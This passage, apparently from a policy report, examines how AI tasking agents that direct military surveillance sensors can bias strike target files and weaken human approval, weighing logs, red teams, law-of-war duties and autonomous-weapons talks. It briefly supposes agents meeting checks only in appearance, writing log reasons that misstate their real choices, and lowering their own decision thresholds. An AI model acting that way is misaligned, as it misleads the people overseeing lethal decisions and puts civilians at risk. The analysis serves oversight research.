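The answer may also depend on how many people are available to ask. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. A smaller staff may include nobody who remembers that the intercept team was busy. Software could instead free people to ask better questions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, handing over technical detail would give military users more time for matters such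 as compliance with the law. Whether commanders use the time that way depends partly on the pace of the war. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, which would leave little time to ask about the back wall of each one.

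## Ways to reveal and correct collection bias

An approver who suspects that nobody filmed a building's back wall needs either a better account of what has already been collected or new collection. A better account uses no drone time, but only new collection can fill the gap, and it takes a sensor away from another task and may come too late.

### Records attached to the target file

A collection log lists every look that staff or software requested, refused, made or discarded, with the reason for each. If the compound's target file included a log, the approver would learn that the intercept team was busy, so the phone's apparent silence isn't evidence of anything. The log would also show looks that found nothing, such as the seven unreported negatives in the earlier example, without the approver having to think to ask for them.

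Scheduling software could write much of the log automatically, so most of the work would be in reading it. One drone could produce dozens of entries a day, and most refusals would be unrelated to the compound. Staff could put the totals on the first page and the details after them. Some entries might reveal sensors that the approver's staff are not cleared to know about, and removing those entries would create a new gap.

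A log can't list a sensor look that nobody thought of. If neither the staff nor the agent asked about families, the log would contain no refused request about them. If a language model writes the reasons in the log, they may not match what actually produced the choice. The log also has to be in the file itself, or it could go unread, like the note an analyst reportedly made about the Minab school in 2019.

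Enke's experiment suggests a log would help, because an on-screen reminder about the missing numbers worked better than practice. This is a reason to show approvers the missing looks rather than train them to remember that some are missing. But the reminder reduced the error and did not eliminate it, and it concerned a few numbers rather than forty looks by several sensors.

A map of unwatched times and places would show that no camera had covered the back wall, even if nobody had asked for a look at it. Software could draw the map by comparing where each camera pointed with the places and hours that matter. Somebody has to choose those hours, because nearly every place goes unwatched nearly all the time. If they choose only daylight, the map could look complete even though no camera was watching when a family came home at dusk. The headquarters would also have to guard the map, since it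 would show the militia where to hide.

The coverage map can overstate what the sensors could detect. It may mark the compound as covered because a drone pointed at it from the front, even if a wall hid the whole yard. A better map would count a spot as watched only when the sensor could have detected something there, as the *AeroBelief* search software does.

Staff could declare the stopping rule with almost no effort by writing that the agent started from a 50 percent probability of hostility and stopped at 95 percent. The approver could then question the starting figure. If only 1 compound in 10 is hostile, the two positive reports that took the agent to 95 percent would raise the probability to 69 percent. The declaration would not reveal an error in the assumed false-alarm rate. It would also be of little use unless the surrounding program enforced the rule, since Zhang and colleagues'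 search agents did not reliably follow written rules.

### A look aimed at the strongest innocent explanation

A commander could require at least one sensor observation designed to find evidence that the target is harmless. Staff would first have to name the most plausible innocent explanation, such as a police post or a family haulage business, and then work out what a sensor would detect if it were true.

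One such look can outweigh several suspicious ones. In the example of the men loading containers into a car, an aid worker's car might go on to a clinic on 60 percent of days and a bomber's on 5 percent. Seeing the car arrive at a clinic would then divide the odds of hostility by 12. If two earlier positive reports had raised the probability of hostility to about 95 percent, this sighting would lower it to about 63 percent.

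In the earlier example with two hours of drone time and a low weight on civilians, requiring the civilian check would have meant skipping the second compound across the river. A larger problem is choosing the right explanation to test, since staff who test for a family home may never consider a police post. An agent could also meet the requirement without making a real check, by filming the gate at noon and reporting no children.

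The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but indirect. Prompts to consider the other side helped students in Brenner and colleagues' experiment and language models in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, but neither experiment involved choosing where to point a camera.

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate method for weighing rival explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the plausible explanations and the evidence, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. For the compound, the grid might look like this:

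| Evidence | Militia base | Police post | Haulage family's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with rifles at the gate | Fits | Fits | Fits if most local men carry rifles |
| Trucks come and go | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A truck leaves shortly before rockets fly | Fits | Hard to explain | Could be coincidence |
| No children seen at the gate | Fits | Fits | Weak evidence against, given the few hours watched |

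The grid clearly shows that rifles and trucks do little to help staff choose between the explanations. But it has no row for the back wall, because it sorts only the evidence they already have.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) gave professionals a realistic analysis task and found that the method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Participants largely agreed on which way each item of evidence pointed, but gave more weight to items that supported their preferred explanation. In *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias in an Intelligence Analysis Scenario*, Whitesmith (2019) tested a version taught to British intelligence staff and found no reduction in confirmation bias.

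Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who had just learned the analysis of competing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, and then combining them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, so the method's failure may be partly due to how people use it.

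These results are a good reason not to treat a completed grid as proof that staff have dealt with bias. They are less relevant to deciding what to observe next, because the researchers supplied the evidence that the analysts weighed. The method might be more useful for tasking, because Mandel and colleagues' trained group was better at judging which information was useful, even though its final probabilities were slightly worse.

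### A second team told to disprove the case

Another remedy is to have people who did not build the case look for the innocent explanation. Armed forces call such a group a red team. American joint doctrine, as the DoD Inspector General (2026) quotes it, describes a red team as an independent capability "to fully explore alternatives in plans and operations".

At the compound, a red team would need its own sensor time, because otherwise it could only reinterpret video of the gate. Reinterpreting existing video might have been enough in Kabul, where the strike cell may already have had the evidence it needed, but at the compound no sensor had recorded what was behind the wall. Reserving two hours of a 12-hour flight for the red team would reduce the original team's collection time by a sixth.

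A red team that has to argue against every strike may do less to correct collection bias than a few officers who actually doubt the strike under review. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three who could request more information before a decision. Groups whose members really disagreed were less prone to seek only supporting information. Appointing one member as devil's advocate worked less well. The participants were choosing what to read for a business decision, so the size of the effect may not carry over to strike cells.

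A headquarters could give the role to a second tasking agent, which would be quicker than assembling a team. But two agents that use the same language model, priors and map may overlook the same things. If neither has an entry for a police post, their agreement adds little. Using different models and separate starting assumptions would reduce the overlap, but instructing the second agent to disagree is not enough to make it independent.

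### The Pentagon's 2022 plan and what remains of it

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which could have made some of these remedies routine. Under the plan, red teams would help avoid mistaken target identification, working independently and continuously, and sometimes also as a deliberate step in the targeting cycle. Other staff would study the civilian environment, meaning the people around a target and the buildings and services they depend on, and bring that knowledge into targeting. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Such a map might have included the family at the compound before anyone drafted a target file.

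Parts of the plan got under way. The Army reopened its red-team school and ran the first course from August to October 2023. The command in charge of the most sensitive special operations wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. The Defense Intelligence Agency took on producing analysis of the civilian environment. But the DoD Inspector General found that the combatant commands' own intelligence products lacked knowledge of that environment, and only three of the ten commands showed that they had at least partly addressed it in their plans.

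In February 2025 officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices stopped work anyway. The Army halted funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm records. According to the DoD Inspector General, the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives when the plan's schedule ended in September 2025, though the Joint Staff argues that one was complete. The Inspector General had rated the work on the civilian environment mostly complete and the work on misidentification and bias partly complete, but now rates both "at risk".

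Civilian protection staff fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, which also reports that US Central Command went from 16 to one before the war in Iran. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* gives Central Command's earlier figure as 10. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects lessons from past strikes, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

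Software now does some of this work. The center developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, and Truthout reports that service members use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", but cites no comparison to support it. Such tools can process more reports than one remaining officer. But if they only search existing data, as the civilian check in Palantir's Target Workbench does, they can't send a drone to the back wall. Using the same platform to find targets and to look for reasons not to strike them also reduces the independence that a red team needs.

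The programme could partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. ProPublica lists three tasks from his memo, all done after a strike: investigating harm, reporting to Congress and paying those harmed. The proposal would also let the regional commands rebuild their teams, which might bring back some checking before strikes. Colby's office told the DoD Inspector General that it expected to finish reviewing the underlying policy by the end of 2026.

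The Pentagon denies abandoning the mission. A spokesperson quoted in ProPublica's *Empty Seat* said it remains committed to its civilian-harm responsibilities and considers civilians in every phase of planning. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, that the Army was breaking the law by defunding the programme. Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from restructuring, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, which puts Smith in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chair, he will have more power to press for the programme's return, but his appointment alone will not restore its staff or school.

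It is hard to tell how well the plan worked while it lasted. ProPublica's sources say the plan's staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Both accounts come from people who used the programme, and they carry some weight because commanders had reason to resent anything that slowed them down. But the Pentagon rejected a 2024 recommendation from congressional auditors to set measures of the plan's effect.

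Casualty figures don't provide a fair test of red teams either. The Pentagon attributes 153 civilian deaths to its operations in 2025, compared with two in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*. All the deaths came from the bombing campaign in Yemen, so the rise may simply reflect more bombing. The military reached its total without visiting sites or interviewing anyone, and the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 258 possible deaths. A fair test would need a more reliable count of mistakes.

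### Reserved random looks

Random looks address the feedback loop in which sensors return to the parts of an area where they have already found something. The commander reserves some of the drone's hours, and a random draw determines where and when they are used.

In the example of the two equally active districts, the drone had stopped visiting the second. If it spends 5 randomly chosen hours a day there, it will average half a detection a day and detect nothing on about 61 percent of days. After 20 days, or 100 hours, it will have made about 10 detections, give or take 3, which is enough to show that the second district is probably about as active as the first. Halving the margin of error would take about 80 days.

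Five hours is more than two-fifths of a 12-hour flight, which is a lot for a headquarters with one drone. At one hour a day, the same estimate would take 100 days, and the militia might have moved by then. If the timing is random rather than fixed, the militia can't learn when to hide its trucks.

Staff can also use random looks to check the sensor's error rates. If the drone films 25 harmless compounds that nobody suspects, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent should produce about 5 positives, and a rate of 40 percent about 10. The difference would matter greatly for every file that assumed the lower rate. Staff could also compare the agent's choices with the random looks, which would ease the NRO's problem of showing that a choice was the best one.

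Reserved looks also provide the minimum coverage needed for Ensign and colleagues' correction for runaway feedback loops in police patrols. But they correct the picture of an area over weeks, which is too slow to help with a strike decision due tonight. If a district has 100 compounds, one random look has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on the compound being considered for a strike.

### Ordering another look

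When a strike decision is pending, the approver's main remedy is to order more sensor coverage. Suppose the file records that sensors watched the compound for a tenth of the relevant time and saw no civilians. Under the earlier assumptions, the probability that civilians are present is 28 percent. If sensors still saw no civilians, that probability would fall to 18 percent with 60 percent coverage and to 8 percent with full coverage.

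If the relevant period is 20 hours, raising coverage from 10 to 60 percent takes ten more hours, most of a flight. There is about a 1 in 8 chance that those hours would reveal civilians. Otherwise, the approver gets a somewhat more reassuring file and a later strike. Whether the added coverage is worth ten hours depends on what else the drone could do and how much harm a mistake would cause. A coverage requirement set in the morning could secure many of those hours before dark, but an approver who first learns of the gap at dusk is too late to get them.

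The target may also leave. If the cell has a 10 percent chance of moving in any given hour, there is only a 35 percent chance that it will still be there after ten hours. Deptula, the retired general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. The harm from a missed strike is real, but it is easier to notice than the benefit of waiting, because a family that survives a cancelled strike seldom appears in anyone's records. Striking without another look is also risky, because the cell may have already left.

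An approver may have authority over the strike but not over the drone, in which case a collection manager has to weigh the approver's request against other needs, such as a convoy or another target. If the best sensor belongs to a different organisation, getting permission to use it may take longer than the approver can wait. Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, argued in 2016 that sensor operators fill one another's gaps partly by negotiating, and that this needs people. Software can now do more of that coordination, but there may still be no drone available.

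Even a granted request may not produce the evidence the approver wanted. If the order is only to look at the compound again, the same tasking agent may decide how to do it, using the same weights and preference for a clear view of the gate. Suppose coverage rises to 60 percent, but the gate camera has only a 20 percent chance of detecting civilians in the yard. If it detected none, the probability that civilians are present would be 27 percent, barely lower than before, although the file would contain six times as many hours of video.

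The approver can reduce this risk by ordering a specific observation, such as watching the yard behind the back wall from 1700 until dark and reporting any children, washing or cooking. Schaffner thought software was best suited to narrow questions like this, with clear targets and limited data, and much less so to open-ended ones. A person outside the agent's control should then check the camera angle and time stamps. Ideally, the analyst who interprets the video would not have read the file, so that knowing about the rifles at the gate doesn't influence what they see in the yard.

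## What law and human-control standards demand of the approver

An approver who orders a drone to film the yard behind the back wall delays the strike and takes the drone away from someone else. The law of war determines whether that order is required or optional. Many of its rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Diplomats wrote those rules for people, decades before software could choose where to point sensors.

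### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. The approver of a strike on the compound clearly decides upon it, and the staff who drafted the target file probably help to plan it. It is much less clear whether the duty applies to an engineer who, months earlier, gave questions about civilians a weight of 0.2.

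The word "feasible" limits the duty. Several governments, including Britain's, declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practically possible, taking into account military as well as humanitarian considerations. It is usually feasible for a drone already overhead to spend twenty minutes over the back wall, but ten more hours of video may not be feasible if the militia's cell is about to leave.

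Article 50 of the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of that person's status. Article 52 makes a similar presumption about places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. A walled compound at the edge of a town could easily be a house, so staff need evidence that the militia uses it before they can treat it as a target.

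These presumptions concern whether the compound is a lawful target. If it is a militia base where a family also lives, a strike may still be lawful, but the attacker must take feasible precautions to limit harm to the family, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A look behind the back wall could help the approver judge both the compound's status and the likely civilian harm, because washing lines might show that it is an ordinary home, or that a base has children in it.

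The presumption of civilian status protects people only if the approver has a doubt. An approver who reads four reports of rifles at the gate, and nothing else, may have no doubt. Collection bias can therefore weaken the presumption even if nobody decides to ignore it. The Protocol sets no probability at which doubt ends, so an agent's 95 percent threshold is a software setting, not a legal standard.

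Lawyers judge a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, not on what investigators discover later. They often call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general who used a scorched-earth policy in northern Norway in the Second World War. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation, although he may have been wrong to think that military necessity required it. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it similarly declared that commanders have to decide on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

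The rule is sensible because without it any honest mistake could look like a crime in hindsight. But it assumes that the available information doesn't depend on the decision under review.

### When an agent decides what is available

Suppose a tasking agent films the gate all day, and the approver signs after reading an accurate file about armed men. If "reasonably available" information means only what was in the file, the approval looks lawful, and the approver is excused for not knowing about the family behind the wall. If it also includes what the approver could have learned by asking a question or ordering a look in the time left, the excuse is much weaker. An approver with three hours and a drone overhead could have found out about the family, but five minutes would not have been enough.

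The wider reading fits Article 57 better, since verifying a target involves more than reading what somebody has supplied. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign also supported it. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) states that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must also direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly during operations.

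On this view, a commander who adopts a tasking agent is choosing part of the intelligence system that the law requires. The commander should therefore find out before the first mission whether the agent ever searches for civilians. An approver who inherits a badly designed agent might have an excuse that the commander who adopted it lacks.

The committee also called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute", and accepted that commanders and aircrews need some discretion over which resources to use and how. It said an investigator should not judge precautions solely by one incident, because a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases.

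That would help a headquarters whose agent has a good record. But the headquarters would need a reliable count of the failures, and a military that checks reports of civilian deaths mainly against its own video may never learn of many of them. The committee also assumed that commanders and aircrews would exercise the discretion themselves, so it had no reason to consider what happens when software does.

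Criminal liability requires more than a breach of the duty to verify. For the offence of unlawful attack, the committee required intention or recklessness, "not simple negligence". An approver who forgot to ask about the back wall would probably have been negligent at most, while one who knew that the agent filmed only gates and signed anyway would be closer to recklessness. This gives approvers an incentive not to learn how an agent chooses what to observe, because the less they know, the harder it is to prosecute them. Their state could still be responsible for failing to verify the target.

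### Two strikes from the tribunal report

On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. The Americans had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. According to the ICTY report, an intelligence officer tried to find the office from its street address, using a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate positions. None of the three maps staff used showed the office or the embassy's current location.

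Reviewers then checked the target's coordinates against information that an analyst had entered in the database, and the committee called this check a "circular process". Late in the targeting process, an intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one and tried to raise the concern, but it didn't reach the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

The committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning could clear an approver who received wrong or incomplete information from a tasking agent. In 1999 there were people within the CIA to hold accountable, and it dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. If the error came from an agent, investigators would have to look to whoever designed, configured or adopted the agent.

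Less than a week after the embassy strike, NATO dropped ten bombs near the village of Koriša in Kosovo, killing as many as 87 civilians, mainly refugees. NATO said that intelligence had identified a military camp and command post there, that the pilot had seen the silhouettes of vehicles, and that nobody had observed civilians immediately before the attack. But the attack came at about 11.30 at night, and a NATO general acknowledged that a pilot could not have seen anyone sleeping in a house.

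In the Koriša file, "no civilians seen" was therefore very weak evidence that no civilians were there, because the last look before the bombs fell could hardly have detected them. The committee found too little credible information to suggest that the aircrew or their superiors had committed a crime. It did not discuss whether anyone should have arranged an earlier look in daylight.

The report is useful evidence of how experienced lawyers understood the duty to verify, but it is not a court judgment. The committee worked entirely from documents, most of them public, and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown in the campaign. It tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. When the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. These limits weaken the report's findings on particular strikes more than its account of the law.

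### States outside the Protocol

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, and Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it either. In 2000 the ICTY committee noted that France had not ratified it, but France joined the following year.

Customary law, which comes from practice that states accept as legally required, still binds these countries. The committee treated the Protocol's definition of a military objective as generally accepted custom. It also listed verification among the duties of all commanders, without exempting Americans. Lawyers disagree about how much of the rest is custom. In September 2026, according to an automated United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at talks on autonomous weapons that mandatory wording in a draft bound it only as far as its existing obligations did, and that accepting the wording did not mean accepting the rules as settled custom.

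Earlier editions of the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law presumed people or objects to be civilian when their status was in doubt. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. That brought the American position much closer to that of the Protocol's members. The manual also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. But its presumption also depends on the information available, so a tasking agent that collects only incriminating evidence could overcome it as easily as the one in Article 52.

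### Do human-control rules cover tasking agents?

Most rules on human control of weapons apply only when software can attack a target by itself. This limits their use in regulating an agent, although they might seem more direct than a general duty to verify.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version, which Davidovic cites in her April 2026 paper, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

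The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an agent that sends an unarmed drone to film the compound. An agent built into an armed drone could be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the directive allows such a weapon to find, track and identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, provided the operator decides which ones to engage. It treats automated cueing as compatible with human judgement, and has no separate test for whether the operator can tell what the software did not observe.

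International talks have taken a similar approach. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts (GGE) has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening during those steps.

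If a person has to approve the strike on the compound, that person intervenes before the attack, so the tasking agent would most likely fall outside the description, even if it had chosen every sensor observation.

The word "functionally" is open to some interpretation. Commenting on an earlier draft, the British campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that "an integrated combination" could imply a single physical unit, when an autonomous weapon's functions may be spread across several. The chair later added "functionally", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. With that wording, an agent in a headquarters and a missile on an aircraft could count as one system if no person had to act between the agent's choice and the attack.

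The experts' chair widened the description further in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This could matter for Anduril's Lattice, which Davidovic says can send tasks to connected weapons as well as sensors. A network that could attack without approval might count as an autonomous weapon even if its owner normally required approval. The chair did not discuss such a case.

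The chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen themselves and a broad category from which the system picks. An approver who authorises a strike on one named compound seems to have chosen it. But if where the agent pointed the sensors determined which compound came up for approval, the agent partly made the choice, and the chair's distinction doesn't cover that case.

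Several of the December draft's provisions would be useful if they did apply to tasking agents. Under the draft, states should limit the duration and area of an operation, and prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. An agent that lowered its own threshold from 95 to 80 percent would probably break that rule. States should also reduce automation bias and unintended bias, including bias in data sets. The draft does not specifically mention bias in the choice of what to observe.

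The experts removed, restored and then removed again the language that would have come closest to requiring a collection log. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the December draft had dropped an earlier provision requiring a weapon's effects to be "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. A similar requirement was back by July 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. But the final report in September left out traceability, explainability, predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

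The report kept some of the substance, including a requirement for human control and judgement. Presenting it to member states, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects it is expected to have in different circumstances (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But the report is not binding, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Russia wanted each state to decide the form of control for itself.

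The ICRC had also proposed confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus is a lawful target only while soldiers use it, so evidence about it soon goes out of date, as does evidence about the compound. The proposal would not have applied to a strike with a human approver, but its reasoning suggests that an approver should want a recent look at any target that is military only because of how people use it.

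The member states met again in November 2026 and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol but have no mandate from states to negotiate one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because the convention's members decide by consensus, any one state can block a stronger text.

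Before 2028, the talks are therefore unlikely to give an approver a binding right to know what an agent left unobserved, and they may not do so even then. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that public information often fails to show how involved people were in a particular attack. This would make even a binding rule hard to enforce.

REAIM, an international process on responsible military AI, takes a broader approach. Davidovic reports that its expert commission considers the whole life of an AI system and warns about the erosion of human judgement in decisions to use force. That concern could cover a tasking agent with no weapon attached, though the commission's guidance is not legally binding.

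### Davidovic's argument against final sign-off

Davidovic argues that language-model agents can defeat the purpose of human-control rules even when a person approves every strike. Her main subject is data fusion, which means combining reports from many sources into one account, but she counts an agent's ability to task sensors among the reasons for her conclusion. In outline, the argument runs:

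1. Proposals for governing AI in warfare require human judgement somewhere in the process that leads to a strike.
2. To serve its purpose, that judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
3. The collection and interpretation of data largely determine why forces strike one target and not another.
4. When a language-model agent does this work, it takes over much of the initiative and interpretation from people.
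5. Human judgement in that part of the process then no longer explains the result, so the requirement is not met.

She uses "explanation" in an ordinary sense, to mean the factors people would mention first if asked why a strike happened. She sets the bar there because governments and scholars want human judgement for different reasons. Some want safer weapons, while others want someone to hold responsible, respect for human dignity or stable institutions. In her view, a person whose judgement had no real influence on the result would serve none of these purposes.

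Four features of the agents support the claim that initiative and interpretation move away from people. First, an agent decides when to look again or consult someone. Second, it interprets its instructions, so even a written rule about when to ask for help may depend on the language model's reading of it. Third, it may change the meaning of a commander's goal when it breaks the goal into smaller tasks. Fourth, its memory of past missions can lead it to treat two apparently identical situations differently, and an observer may be unable to tell whether it had extra information or made a mistake.

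Davidovic anticipates the objection that a person still makes the final decision. She compares that person to a prosecutor who receives only part of a police file. The police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person, and the officer's omission explains that mistake more than the prosecutor's decision does.

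She concludes that when agents displace human judgement as the real explanation for a strike, final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". Sign-off could even do harm if governments relied on it and neglected better testing and safeguards. She doesn't think a ban on these agents is realistic, but leaves open whether one would be right in an ideal world.

The prosecutor comparison shows that a sincere decision-maker can be powerless to correct a misleading file. In that case, however, the police officer already had the alibi, so the prosecutor could have found it by demanding the whole file. At the compound, nobody has filmed the yard, so even an approver who demanded every record would find no picture of the family. The approver would have to learn that the yard had not been filmed and then have a sensor film it.

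There is also a gap between steps 3 and 5. An agent's choice of where to look may explain why this compound reached the approver and the one across the river did not, but the approver's judgement could still explain why forces struck it instead of waiting. Suppose the approver saw that the back wall was unwatched, ordered a look and cancelled the strike after seeing children. Human judgement would be the main reason the family survived, even though an agent had chosen all the earlier looks.

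So Davidovic is right about an approver who can only accept or reject what the agent supplies, but her conclusion is too strong for one who could have learned that a sensor look was missing and ordered it in time. The same test shows how much the main replies to her argument establish.

### Human staff have always filtered evidence

No commander has ever seen all the evidence. Collection managers refused requests and analysts shortened reports long before language models existed. The Belgrade embassy strike shows that a human process can repeat one person's error until it looks verified. The filter in Davidovic's example is a police officer, so the example alone can't prove that using software instead makes the prosecutor's judgement less real.

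This reply shows that incomplete files are an old problem, but it doesn't show that approvers can correct them. In 1999 at least one officer doubted the target's location, and a senior manager could have learned of that doubt if someone had passed it on. According to the ICTY report, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering later explained that the reviewers had never consulted anyone who might have recognised the building. The managers could have asked such people, but the process failed to connect them.

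In the compound case, a human collection manager might forget or lie, but would probably know that the sensors hadn't covered the back wall. A good collection log from an agent could be more complete than the manager's memory, but a list of only the looks the agent made would leave the approver worse off than with a human manager. The approver's ability to question the filtering matters more here than whether a person or a program did it.

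### Commanders can exercise control in advance

A commander can control a search by setting its priorities, area, duration and limits beforehand, without supervising every sensor observation. Several governments take this view of autonomous weapons. Türkiye told the September talks that human control does not require constant, direct control at every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. The GGE on LAWS draft also relies partly on limits that people set before an attack.

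Advance control can work even if the approver never notices a gap in the evidence. If the commander orders that a sensor must film every side of a building before a file goes forward, the agent must film the back or report that it couldn't. If it reports that it couldn't, the approver knows which view is missing and can order it. This meets the test better than relying on the approver to think of the right question when the file arrives.

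Davidovic replies that an agent can reinterpret its instructions and change its plan so much that the original human intention no longer explains the result. This is a serious problem for a broad order such as "find out whether the cell is there", which leaves the agent to decide whether families matter, but a much smaller one for a fixed coverage requirement that an ordinary program enforces. She herself proposes similar safeguards that no language model interprets.

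Advance control fails when nobody anticipated the question. A requirement to film every side of the building would not send a sensor to the police headquarters to check whether the armed men are officers. The commander who sets the limits and the approver who signs may be different people. If the approver has never seen the limits, they can't tell whether the file shows no civilians because a search found none or because there was an instruction not to search.

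Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise such agents during an operation, because the agents process too much data too quickly. She expects that any useful monitor would have to be another AI system with its own interpretations. This is convincing if the aim is to follow all of an agent's reasoning, but an approver doesn't need to do that to find out whether a camera covered the yard. A conventional program could answer that question by mapping the places that went unwatched, and a person could check the map against the video.

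### Better tasking could improve verification

The strongest practical reply is that an agent might do the job better. Davidovic concedes that agents are probably better than people at choosing which sensors to task, because they can process far more data. If an agent finds families that busy staff would miss, refusing to use it could be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. The ICTY committee's requirement to use available technical means supports the same conclusion.

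But better tasking doesn't guarantee better verification, because approvers currently catch some of their staff's omissions. If human staff leave out a crucial look in 10 of every 100 files, and the approver notices 4 of these gaps and orders the looks, 6 strikes go ahead without them. An agent that omits only 5 crucial looks is an improvement even if the approver notices none of the gaps. An agent that omits 7 also chooses looks better than the staff do, but if the approver can no longer see any of the gaps, 7 strikes go ahead without a crucial look instead of 6.

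These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a fielded tasking agent, but they show that an army should measure the agent and the approver together. If the approver still caught gaps at the old rate of 4 in 10, an agent that omitted 7 looks would leave about 4 uncorrected, and the army would benefit from both the better software and the human check.

An agent could pass such a trial even if the approver contributed nothing. That might be acceptable to someone who wants human judgement only for safety, but not to someone who wants a person to be responsible for each strike, because the approver could not have learned which sensor observations were still missing.

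### Commanders keep the decision

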